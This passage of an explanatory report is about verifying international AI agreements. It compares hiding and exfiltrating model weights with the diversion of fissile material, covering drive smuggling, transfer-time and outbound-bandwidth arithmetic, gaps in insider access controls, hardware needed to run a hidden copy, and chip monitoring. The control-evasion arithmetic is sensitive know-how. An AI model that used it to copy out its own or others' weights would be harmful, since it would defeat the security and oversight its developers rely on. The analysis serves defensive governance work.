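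Random-looking data is not suspicious in itself, because modern phones and many laptops encrypt their storage by default, and companies encrypt portable drives in case an employee loses one. An agreement could require the holder of a device to unlock it on request and treat a refusal as a breach, but inspectors looking for weights would then be reading trade secrets and private messages. Many developers and governments would resist that.

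Banning storage devices from the rooms where people can reach the weights is simpler. An inspector then only has to check whether a device is present, and scanners and dogs can help. The ban also covers laptops, cameras, many technicians' tools, and phones, some of which now have 2 TB of storage. Failed drives have to stay inside until someone destroys them. A large data centre replaces drives regularly, so it would need a register of serial numbers to show that every drive is still in place or has been destroyed. Even nuclear weapons laboratories have lost track of drives holding secret data. A complete register would show that no registered drive is missing, but someone could still carry out a copy on an unregistered one.

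The ban can be enforced only at a gate, so it doesn't help if a copy left before inspections began. Inspectors would then be looking for an object weighing a few grams that could be anywhere in a country full of identical ones. They would need a tip-off, a witness or some record of the copying to have a reasonable chance of finding it.

### How long a network transfer takes

The time to send a file is

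time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ link speed in bits per second

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so the transfer time is 8 times the file size divided by the network speed. A 1.56 TB copy at 1 Gbit/s takes 8 × 1.56 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 12,480 seconds, or about 3.5 hours. The table compares this copy with Unsloth's "1-bit" version of Kimi K3, Kimi K3 expanded to BF16, and a 20 TB model.

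| Size of copy | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 TB | 13 hours | 79 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| 5.56 TB | 5.1 days | 12 hours | 74 minutes |
| 20 TB | 18.5 days | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |

These are minimum times, because addressing and error correction use a few per cent of a connection's capacity, and other users or a slow receiver can reduce the speed far more. Many households can buy a 1 Gbit/s connection, and data centres commonly have links of 100 Gbit/s or more. At 100 Gbit/s, even 20 TB would take 27 minutes.

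Someone watching the network can usually see where data is going, when, and how much is sent, but not what it contains if the sender has encrypted it. The amount alone is a weak clue on the public internet. Crucial estimates that an hour of 4K video takes up 24 GB, so a 1.56 TB copy of Kimi K3 is as large as 65 hours of footage, which a film company might send in a week. The same amount of data would be much more conspicuous if it left a group of computers that normally sends out short text answers. Monitoring therefore works best close to the weights, where the normal traffic is known and limited.

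Once files have reached the public internet, measuring traffic is little use. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. With BitTorrent, each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so the first uploader needs to send little more than one complete copy.

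The four LLaMA models had about 117 billion parameters in total, or 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Downloading all four at 100 Mbit/s would take about five hours. The smallest model alone was 13 GB and would take 18 minutes. Roughly a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published the first version of llama.cpp, which could run the smallest model on a laptop in 4-bit form.

A limit on outgoing traffic at Meta would not have prevented this leak, because Meta had chosen to send the files to many people outside the company, any of whom could pass them on. Larger files might have slowed the spread, but probably not by much. Kimi K3's download is almost seven times the size of the whole LLaMA set, and people all over the world have downloaded it since July.

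### When size helps the defender

Anthropic limits outgoing traffic as part of its ASL-3 protections (AI Safety Level 3, the company's standard for models that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says these limits can "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage" and describes them as more unusual and experimental than the company's other controls.

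If an attacker can send R bits per second without setting off an alarm, and somebody discovers and stops the intrusion after T seconds, the attacker gets R × T ÷ 8 bytes. The defender has the advantage if that is less than the smallest copy the attacker would find useful.

Suppose the defenders expect to discover any intruder within 30 days. To keep a 20 TB file from getting out in that time, they must hold the attacker's transfer rate below 62 Mbit/s. For 1.56 TB the limit is 4.8 Mbit/s, about the rate of one high-definition video stream, and for the 0.59 TB version it is 1.8 Mbit/s. A developer that bases its limit on the size of its own BF16 files would set it far too high, because an attacker inside the system may be able to compress the weights before sending them. Better compression methods reduce the protection that file size gives defenders, and larger models increase it.

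How much an intruder can take depends as much on how long they go undetected as on the transfer rate, so a rate limit without monitoring only delays the theft. At the same rate, an intruder who goes undetected for ten months can take ten times as much as one caught in 30 days.

Limiting the total amount of data that leaves a data centre gives stricter protection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. That is well under 1% of Kimi K3. But a data centre that serves customers has to keep sending them answers, so the total grows over time. If the limit were 10 GB a day, an attacker who could somehow use all of it would get 1.56 TB out in 156 days and 0.59 TB in 59.

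The limit has to be high enough for legitimate users. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a group of computers that produces a million tokens per second sends out about 4 MB per second, or 32 Mbit/s, before any overhead. At that rate, its ordinary answers add up to 1.56 TB, the size of Kimi K3's weights, in 4.5 days. An attacker who took over the whole connection would cut off the customers, and somebody would notice. However, if the limit were 20% above normal traffic, an attacker could use the spare 0.8 MB per second to send the weights in 23 days. A service that produces images or video needs a much higher limit, which gives an attacker correspondingly more spare capacity.

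*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes to widen the gap by compressing the answers. Text is highly predictable, so a good language model can encode it in very few bits. If the million tokens per second could be compressed to a tenth of their size, the whole service would need only 0.4 MB per second, and sending 1.56 TB would take 45 days even if an attacker used the entire connection. The attacker could not compress the weights nearly as much, because lossless compression removes only about 5% of 4-bit files like Kimi K3's. Reducing the weights' precision would shrink them further but make the model worse.

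The paper also sketches a layered design in which the most capable model never sends output directly to users. A less capable "gateway" model writes the full answers. When it needs help, it queries the stronger model, which can reply with only a few bits, such as a series of yes-or-no answers. If each exchange leaked 10 bits, an attacker would need about 1.25 trillion exchanges to extract 1.56 TB. The gateway would have a looser output limit, so its own weights would be easier to steal. Users would also depend on the gateway to send the right queries. It is hard to see how that could work for a task like writing a long program, where the stronger model's contribution may be spread through the whole answer.

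All of this assumes that the limit covers every way out. Anthropic could not yet be confident of that in 2025, and its report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do. Its models also run on the computers of outside cloud providers. Anthropic requires these providers to have security controls equivalent to its own, but its examples, such as audit logs and approval for access, do not include limits on outgoing traffic. The company thought it might eventually have to confine the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and regarded the traffic limits as preparation for that.

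An air gap would stop most transfers over a network, but not someone carrying the weights out on a drive. Anthropic guards against that mainly by controlling who can read the weights. An employee who needs access has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. But the ASL-3 standard covers only "basic" insiders, defined as people without even temporary access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access or can request it, including the employees best placed to copy the weights to a drive, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard's scope.

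Inspectors could use the same arithmetic without relying on the owner's limits. They could install their own meter on every outgoing line of a declared site and count the bytes without reading them. As long as the total stays below the size of the smallest useful copy, no complete copy has left by those lines since the meter began counting. At a site that only stores weights, or tests models without serving the public, the total might stay below that size for months or years. The service in the example above would exceed it within days, and the inspectors would then have to judge whether the traffic was really answers to customers.

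## What hardware a hidden copy needs before it is useful

Kimi K3's files fit on a memory card that weighs a quarter of a gram. A standard server that can run the model at full speed weighs 168 kg, costs at least $300,000 and draws up to 14.5 kW, about as much as ten room heaters. Slower machines, even a laptop, can also run it. The amount of equipment someone has to hide along with the copy therefore depends on how quickly they want answers and how many people will use it.

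### Fitting the model into memory

A computer has to read the weights again for every token, so AI chips have very fast memory next to the processor, and a model runs best if all its weights fit there. Servers usually hold eight such chips. Eight NVIDIA H200s, with 141 GB each, have 1.13 TB in total, which is too little for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB. According to iFactory's *NVIDIA DGX B200 vs B300*, eight B200s have about 1.5 TB, which is slightly too little. Eight B300s have enough, with 2.3 TB according to NVIDIA's user guide or 2.1 TB according to its product page.

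Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in one B300 server, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for running models. Besides the weights, the server's memory has to hold intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model keeps so that it does not have to process those tokens again at every step. A user who ran Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s reported on Hugging Face that the weights filled 103 GB of each chip's memory and the software set aside another 8 GB for these results. That was enough for about 309,000 tokens across all conversations, less than a third of what Kimi K3 can accept in a single conversation. An older design would need more memory for the same amount of text, because most of Kimi K3's attention layers keep a record of fixed size however long the text is.

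Compressed versions need less memory. Unsloth recommends 880 GB of memory for one of its "2-bit" files, which eight H200s could provide, and 610 GB for its smallest "1-bit" file. A compact copy of GPT-5.5 would need two B300 servers if it takes up 2.6 TB, as Li's central estimate implies.

### How quickly a computer can read the weights

The speed at which a computer can read the weights sets a minimum time per token. For each token, Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters, or 58 GB at 4.5 bits each. A drive that reads 10 GB per second would take about six seconds to supply them, if the computer kept none of them in memory. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, eight B300s have a combined memory speed of 62 TB per second, so they could read the same weights in about a millisecond.

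Those times are somewhat optimistic, because 4.5 bits per parameter is an average over the whole file. Every token uses the roughly 57 billion parameters outside the experts, which Moonshot AI stores at 16 bits each, for a total of 114 GB. The chosen experts add 26 GB. With the files as released, the minimum time per token is about 14 seconds from the drive and 2.3 milliseconds from the chips, so the chips are still about 6,000 times faster.

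Actual systems are slower. The vLLM project measured 118 tokens per second for one user on sixteen GB300 chips, or 8.5 milliseconds per token, although sixteen chips can read the weights twice as fast as eight. The chips also spend time exchanging partial results in every layer and starting many small calculations. Speculative decoding raised the speed to 370 tokens per second. In this technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and Kimi K3 checks them together, so it can produce several tokens each time the chips read the weights.

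Serving several people at once is also more efficient, because each time a chip reads the weights, it can apply them to many conversations. The sixteen H200s produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. Total output was almost nine times higher, though each of the 54 users got fewer than three tokens per second.

### Trillion-parameter models on a desk

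A mixture-of-experts model can run on a computer whose memory is much too small to hold it. The computer keeps in memory the parameters that every token uses and fetches the chosen experts from the drive. Willison (2026) noted in March that someone had run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 this way on a laptop with 96 GB of memory.

A program called WASTE did the same with Kimi K3 on a 64 GB laptop, according to its developers' description on Hugging Face. Re-encoding the experts at about 3 bits per weight first reduced the files to 1.05 TB. The laptop then had to read about 17 GB of expert data from the drive for each token, and it produced roughly one token every three seconds. With the files on an external USB drive, each token took 13 seconds, so a small portable drive is better suited to carrying a copy than to running it.

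Other people have linked desktop computers so that the whole model fits in their combined memory. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (2025) tested four of Apple's Mac Studio desktops, which together cost just under $40,000 and ran Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, at about 30 tokens per second. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reported about 25 tokens per second for the same model. The software company MindStudio described a demonstration of a quantized Kimi K3 on four Mac Studios with 512 GB each. It ran more slowly than K2 Thinking, as expected given that it uses more than three times as many parameters per token. A benchmark on the site of oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, reports running Kimi K2.6 on a single Mac Studio at 3.3 bits per parameter.

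| Hardware | Model | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 64 GB | Kimi K3 at about 3 bits, read from the drive | 0.33 |
| One Mac Studio with 512 GB | Kimi K2.6 at 3.3 bits | 21 |
| Four Mac Studios costing about $40,000 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 25 to 30 |
| Four Mac Studios with 2 TB in all | Kimi K3, quantized | 15 |
| Sixteen H200 chips | Kimi K3 as released | 17 |
| Sixteen GB300 chips | Kimi K3 as released | 118, or 370 with speculative decoding |

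For one user, the four desktops were almost as fast as the sixteen H200s. The comparison is rough, because the H200 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and has to convert the weights as it runs, and because the results come from different people using different software. It still shows that one person can run a model of this size at a tolerable speed without data-centre equipment.

### What different uses reveal

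The laptop is the hardest of these machines to detect, but it has little practical use. At 0.33 tokens per second, it produces about 28,000 tokens a day, or 21,000 words, and these include the reasoning that Kimi K3 always does before it answers. It reads hardly any faster. At the 0.47 tokens per second measured for WASTE, a document of 100,000 tokens would take two and a half days. In MindStudio's demonstration, the four desktops took about four hours to build the visible part of a web application. The same job would take at least a week on the laptop, though a patient person could still get answers to a few important questions.

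The four desktops are much more useful and almost as discreet. Geerling measured under 250 watts per machine, so all four together use less power than a hair dryer. Buying them would attract little attention, because video producers and engineers use the same computers. A workstation built around one GB300 chip is faster. It has 748 GB of memory, about a third of it very fast, which by Unsloth's figures is enough to hold a "1-bit" Kimi K3. StorageReview's *MSI XpertStation WS300 Review* measured 36 to 43 tokens per second on models of 307 to 433 GB, in tests that assumed unusually good results from speculative decoding. The workstation has a 1,600-watt power supply, and pi3g's *NVIDIA DGX Station GB300 compared with 4x / 8x RTX PRO 6000* lists it at about $105,000.

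A small group that wants quick answers from the full model needs something like the eight-chip B300 server, which the cloud company Runpod recommends for evaluation and for internal use by a few people at a time. iFactory puts its price at $300,000 to $350,000, but also says the server requires liquid cooling, while NVIDIA's guide describes one cooled by fans. StorageReview offers better evidence for the price, saying that the server costs about as much as four of the GB300 workstations. Four would cost $420,000 at pi3g's price.

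The server turns nearly all its electricity into heat. At full load it gives off up to 14.5 kW, and its fans move about 42 cubic metres of air a minute. It would be loud and hot in a flat, but many workshops and restaurant kitchens use as much power. The average draw can also be far below the maximum. In tests of Kimi K2.5 on a server with eight AMD chips, Vultr's *GPU Power and Thermal Monitoring* (2026) recorded an average of 3.1 kW for the chips, four of which were idle. An electricity bill alone would therefore be weak evidence of such a server.

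The group could also rent chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* lists prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip per hour, or $18 to $24 per hour for eight. The cloud company Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour. Renting leaves no chip purchase for an inspector to find, but the provider has billing records and could notice a customer uploading more than a terabyte. Neither would help an inspector if the provider belongs to the party breaking the agreement.

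Offering the model to the public, or training it further, takes far more equipment. According to GMI Cloud, Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for a production service. Adjusting all of Kimi K3's weights would require storing 33 to 44 TB of training state, which would fill the memory of roughly 20 B300 servers. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the token uses, so training on a trillion more tokens would take 6 × 104 billion × 1 trillion, or 6.2 × 10²³, operations. If each server performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, about a seventh of its rated 8-bit speed, 20 servers would need five weeks.

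| Use | Hardware | Maximum power | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slow instance | Four Mac Studios | under 1 kW | $40,000 |
| A small group | 8 B300 chips | 14.5 kW | $300,000 to $420,000 |
| A production service | 64 B300 chips | 116 kW | $2.4 to $3.4 million |
| Further training of all the weights | 160 B300 chips | 290 kW | $6 to $8.4 million |

The last two rows multiply the figures for one server and leave out networking and cooling. A site that draws 290 kW around the clock needs a substantial grid connection and an industrial cooling system, and someone has to order the chips. A service with millions of users would need many times more hardware. However, some kinds of further training need much less hardware than the table suggests. Someone who only wants to remove a model's refusals can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra parameters, which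 takes little more memory than running the model.

### The case for monitoring chips

These differences suggest that an agreement should focus on chips and data centres rather than files. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument for this approach. AI development depends on data, algorithms and computing hardware. Only the hardware is physical, so it is the easiest of the three to control in a way that others can check. Specialised chips also outperform other hardware by so much that they should stay important even if the methods of building AI change.

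A stolen or hidden copy of a model's weights does not come with the hardware to run it. A factory has to make each chip, someone has to buy it, and it uses power whenever it runs. Inspectors who can't find the copy may therefore still be able to stop anyone from using it on a large scale.

Counting chips would not be enough, because a declared data centre could run a forbidden model among its legitimate work. If none of its power went to cooling, a 100 MW site could run almost 7,000 B300 servers, so each would use about 0.015% of the total. Harack and colleagues therefore want to verify what the chips compute. One of their schemes would put special-purpose verification devices in data centres and create another data centre, checked by all parties, where programs could examine sensitive information without revealing it. They conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre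 computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

Their proposals are meant to work under pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. Another is that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. Both assumptions make inspection harder. A hidden copy adds to the difficulty because chip monitoring is most likely to catch the training of a frontier model, which takes enormous amounts of hardware, and someone who has the finished weights can skip that step.

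### Where chip monitoring falls short

Even very good monitoring would miss some chips. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99.9% of them, the remaining 1,000 would fill 125 eight-chip servers, each able to run Kimi K3. These numbers are illustrative, but any realistic margin of error is likely to be larger than the eight chips a small group needs. The count would also exclude the Mac Studios unless the agreement covered powerful desktop computers, which would mean tracking machines that many ordinary businesses own.

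The sixteen H200s that produced 147 tokens per second would generate 12.7 million tokens a day, or about 9.5 million words. That is far too little for a country that wants to use AI throughout its economy or automate a large research programme, so chip monitoring would be a real obstacle to either. But it could support dozens of agents searching for software flaws, or a small team that wants technical help with a weapon. Against these harms, monitoring chips is a much weaker safeguard than keeping the weights from getting out.

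Hardware also improves while the hidden file stays the same size. The B300 has twice as much memory as the H200, so Kimi K3 now fits in one server instead of two. If the price of suitable hardware halved every three years, the equivalent of a $300,000 server would cost under $40,000 after nine years. But memory does not always increase with performance. Apple (2026) announced a new Mac Studio in August with up to 4.3 times the performance, but its maximum memory is 512 GB, the same as in the larger machines that Geerling tested. A holder who needs 2 TB would still have to link four of them.

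Nevo noted that an old copy loses competitive value as newer models overtake it, and freely available models have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best score on Artificial Analysis's index among open models that run on one type of laptop rose from 14 to 33 when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. That model also ran about five times faster than its predecessor, because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token. But a copy that was too expensive to run when somebody hid it may become cheap to run while it is still dangerous.

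The holder can also leave the copy switched off until monitoring ends or breaks down, then restart it within minutes if the hardware is ready. The sixteen H200s were answering requests 13 minutes after the user started the software, and Hyperstack's 32 H100s took 11 minutes. Inspectors who lost access to a site for a week could therefore miss almost a week of use. If they monitored chips for ten years and then stopped, they would have delayed the use of a hidden copy by ten years, which helps only if defences against that model have improved by then or the model has become obsolete.

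## How weights compare with fissile material

Many of the methods proposed for inspecting AI come from nuclear inspectors, who have spent more than half a century checking that material for power stations does not end up in bombs. Those methods depend on the physical properties of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the main materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Uranium is considered highly enriched when the share reaches 20%, and weapons commonly use about 90%.

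### A bomb's worth of material fits in a bag

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a figure called the significant quantity. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium.

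According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, these figures exist to set the frequency of inspections and allow for losses during manufacture, but people often mistake them for the least a bomb requires or for the typical amount. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small.

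Neither amount takes up much space. Plutonium metal in its densest form weighs 19.8 grams per cubic centimetre, so 8 kg has a volume of 404 cubic centimetres and would make a sphere about 9 cm across. At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of uranium-235 comes in 27.8 kg of uranium metal, which would make a sphere about 14 cm across. A memory card with Kimi K3 on it is far smaller, but a bomb's worth of either metal also fits in a bag, so nuclear inspection has never depended on the material being bulky.

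The closest equivalent to a significant quantity for weights is the smallest copy that is still useful. Compression keeps shrinking that copy, while the amount of plutonium in a weapon changes slowly. Plutonium stolen from different plants can also be combined, so two thefts of 4 kg give 8 kg, whereas half the weights of one model and half of another do not make a working model.

### Radiation gives plutonium away more readily than uranium

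Some heavy atoms split without any outside trigger and release neutrons, a process called spontaneous fission. Plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, which often splits this way. At the 6% share typical of weapons, 8 kg of plutonium emits about 500,000 neutrons per second. The 27.8 kg of highly enriched uranium emits about 45. Neutrons pass easily through most dense metals, and the natural background contains few of them. The Federation of American Scientists describes neutrons from spontaneous fission as "difficult to shield and easy to detect".

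Highly enriched uranium is detectable mainly by its gamma rays. Most of these have low energy, so shielding absorbs them readily, and ordinary cargo can mask the rest because bananas, cat litter and concrete are also slightly radioactive. IAEA inspectors can measure plutonium by counting the neutrons it emits, but to measure uranium they often have to send neutrons into it and count those released when its atoms split.

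| | 8 kg of plutonium | 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% | Kimi K3 on a memory card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 8 kg | 27.8 kg | 0.26 g |
| Volume | 0.4 litres | 1.5 litres | 0.0002 litres |
| Neutrons per second | about 500,000 | about 45 | none |
| Heat in storage | about 18 watts | under 0.1 watts | none |

Scientific American's *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling*, written by two of the people involved, describes how ABC News tested border controls by shipping a 6.8 kg cylinder of depleted uranium to the United States in 2002 and again in 2003. Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment, and it cannot fuel a bomb. US customs officers picked out both containers for extra screening but released them without finding the cylinder.

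Customs replied that its monitors would have caught real bomb material, according to Physics Today's *Detectors could miss bomb-grade uranium at ports, group warns*, but the testers calculated that lightly shielded highly enriched uranium would give an equally faint signal. The DHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US Department of Homeland Security, found that the radiation monitors at ports could detect both kinds of uranium, but that certain factors reduced this ability. Both positions can be true, because a monitor can detect bare uranium and still miss a shielded piece.

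The tests are more than twenty years old and equipment has improved since, but they show that radiation is an unreliable way to detect one of the two materials. A nuclear inspector who suspects a particular container can still bring better instruments, measure for longer or probe it with neutrons. No such instrument could show whether a drive holds model weights or other files.

Nuclear work also leaves traces after the material has gone. Centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, scatter tiny particles, so inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the IAEA took such samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A computer may keep a record of a copying job, but its owner can erase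 the record or destroy the machine, and the room will hold no trace of the model.

### A theft of plutonium leaves a shortfall

Nobody can take plutonium from a store and leave the same amount behind. Material accountancy makes use of this fact. At the end of each period, usually about a year, the operator measures everything on site and compares the result with the books. The IAEA calls any difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

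MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 290 kg. It should have 130 kg left. If the operator measures only 122 kg, the MUF is 8 kg, one significant quantity.

That gap does not prove theft, because measurements have errors. If the plant only stores sealed, numbered items, the MUF should be zero, and any other result means something is wrong. A reprocessing plant handles plutonium as liquid and powder, some of which clings to pipes or leaves with the waste. The IAEA expects a typical error of about 1% there. On 300 kg that is 3 kg, so a gap of 8 kg would be alarming. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest operator would have a gap that large in fewer than one year in 200. At a plant handling 3,000 kg, the typical error would be 30 kg, and an honest operator would be 8 kg or more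 short in about four years out of ten.

An inspector who wants few false alarms has to ignore small discrepancies in the material accounts. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a theft has to be about 3.3 times the typical measurement error for the inspector to have a 95% chance of detecting it. That is 10 kg at the smaller plant and about 100 kg, or 12 significant quantities, at the larger one. The IAEA therefore also watches for protracted diversion, in which someone removes a little at a time so that measurement error hides each loss.

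Real balances can be much closer than this. The Japanese campaign group CNIC reproduces the 2007 figures for part of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. That part began the year with 737 kg of separated plutonium, separated another 1,880 kg and ended with 2,612 kg. The gap of roughly 6 kg includes waste and radioactive decay as well as measurement differences, and is less than one significant quantity.

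### The Tokai shortfall

The Tokai reprocessing plant, about 100 km north of Tokyo, had a much larger gap. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that this was enough for 25 bombs and that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg in all. An official blamed poor measurement and miscalculation. The ministry responsible ruled out illicit removal, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003).

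Two months later the ministry cut the figure to 59 kg and attributed the discrepancy to a calculation error, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported. The IAEA, which had inspected the plant since 1977, said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* adds that the agency had been working with the operators on better measurements and had agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the liquid waste in the plant's storage tanks.

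The first figure, 206 kg, is about 3% of the plutonium the plant should have produced, three times the error that the IAEA expects of a reprocessing plant. The revised figure, 59 kg, is just under 1%, but it is still more than seven significant quantities. Comparing the 25-year total with 1% also makes the plant look more accurate than it was, because random errors partly cancel out over time. Tokai extracted about 276 kg a year on average, so a 1% error would be 2.8 kg a year. If such errors were random, they would typically add up to about 14 kg after 25 years. A gap of 59 kg suggests an error in the same direction year after year, such as overestimating the plutonium in the incoming fuel or underestimating the amount in the waste.

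At Tokai, a government, an operator and international inspectors worked together for 25 years and still could not say where several bombs' worth of plutonium had gone, though none of this is evidence of theft. Britain's Sellafield plant also could not account for nearly 66 pounds (30 kg) of plutonium in 2005, an amount the UK Atomic Energy Authority considered normal by international standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*.

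A plutonium shortfall, even an ambiguous one, gives inspectors something to investigate. The missing material still exists somewhere, and sometimes it turns up. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, describes a shortfall of 154 pounds (70 kg) at a plutonium fuel plant, also in Tokai. Officials confirmed that the material had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it.

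### The same balance for weights

A material balance for weights would have to count copies. Suppose a data centre starts the year with two registered copies of Kimi K3, receives one more and erases none. It should then have three copies, which take up 4.68 TB. If an inspector finds all three and their hashes match the original, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero.

Suppose that an employee also copied the files to a memory card in March and took it home. The data centre still has three copies and 4.68 TB, and the MUF is still zero. A byte count already has no error, unlike any measurement at Tokai. Better measurement would not help, because the theft did not change the quantity that the inspector counts.

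The data centre could list every new copy as an addition, much as a reactor operator lists the plutonium that forms in the fuel. Inspectors can check the operator's figure because a reactor's power output determines roughly how much plutonium it makes. Copying a file uses up no ingredient that inspectors could measure. If the owner leaves a copy off the list and takes it elsewhere, nothing left in the building contradicts the list.

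A dishonest holder of weights has less to conceal than a state that diverts nuclear material, because copying a model leaves the original in place for an inspector to see. The IAEA's examples of how states might hide a diversion include false records, dummy items in place of the missing ones, and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection. Each of these carries a risk of discovery, and someone who has copied a model needs none of them.

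The IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which show whether anyone could have reached the material since the last count. Inspectors could put the same devices on servers and network connections, but they would have to rely on them more. If someone breaks a seal on a plutonium container, inspectors measure the contents again, which normally settles whether any is missing. Copying model weights leaves the original files intact, so if someone broke a server's seal even once, no later inspection could rule out that the weights had been copied.

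Losing access altogether also does more damage. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to inspect the Iranian nuclear sites affected by the June 2025 war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Its estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, dates from the day the war began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the agency can no longer determine the stockpile's size, composition or location. By November the agency did not know exactly where an enrichment site at Isfahan was, or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

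This is a serious failure, since 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains enough uranium-235 for about ten significant quantities. The old figure is still useful because uranium does not multiply in storage, so unless Iran has enriched more since then, inspectors are looking for no more than 440.9 kg. But if inspectors lost access to a data centre for a year, their earlier count of copies of the weights would put no limit on how many existed afterwards.

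### Making more

A group that steals 8 kg of plutonium has only that amount, and uses it up if it builds and detonates a bomb. To get more, it has to steal again or run a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Making bomb material from uranium also takes industrial equipment. The IAEA treats 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, because turning it into highly enriched uranium means separating out a small fraction of the metal. The IAEA estimates that this and the remaining steps to finished bomb components would take 3 to 12 months, even if all the necessary plants already existed. For metal that is already suitable for a bomb, its estimate is 7 to 10 days.

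Someone with a copy of Kimi K3 and the hardware ready can make a second copy and have it answering questions in about half an hour. Running the model does not use up the weights. Under the IAEA's principle that inspectors should detect a diversion before anyone can use the material, inspections of weights would have to be almost continuous.

Because making fissile material requires large plants, inspectors can also put an upper limit on how much a country could have hidden. This is hardest in countries that already have nuclear weapons, because they produced large stocks before anyone monitored them. In a chapter of Göttsche and Glaser's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, Sharon Squassoni and Malte Göttsche conclude that the IAEA's present methods would be insufficient in those countries. They propose reconstructing how much each plant produced over its lifetime, which is called nuclear archaeology.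 For example, if the records show that a country made 100 tonnes but it declares 99, one tonne is unaccounted for.

Inspectors could attempt something similar with AI by reconstructing what each large data centre has trained. They might find a model that a developer had failed to declare. They would not learn how many copies of it exist, because the computing power used for training limits how many models a developer can produce but not how many copies it can make.

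### What Baker drew from the nuclear record

Baker reviewed treaties meant to stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties that limited the American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure, though weaker, earlier systems did fail. As far as the public knows, no country has acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against their spread, although seven members have pursued them.

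The details of this record are less reassuring about the chances of finding a hidden copy of a model. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive inspections. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which those inspections did not find. Part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited, and other governments learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War.

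Governments responded by creating Additional Protocols, agreements that give inspectors much wider access to undeclared places. Baker knows of only one country, Iran, that has pursued a weapons programme while such a protocol applied, and Iran denies that it did. A clean record with so few attempts is weak evidence that the stronger system works. Baker also points out that a successfully hidden programme would not appear in the record.

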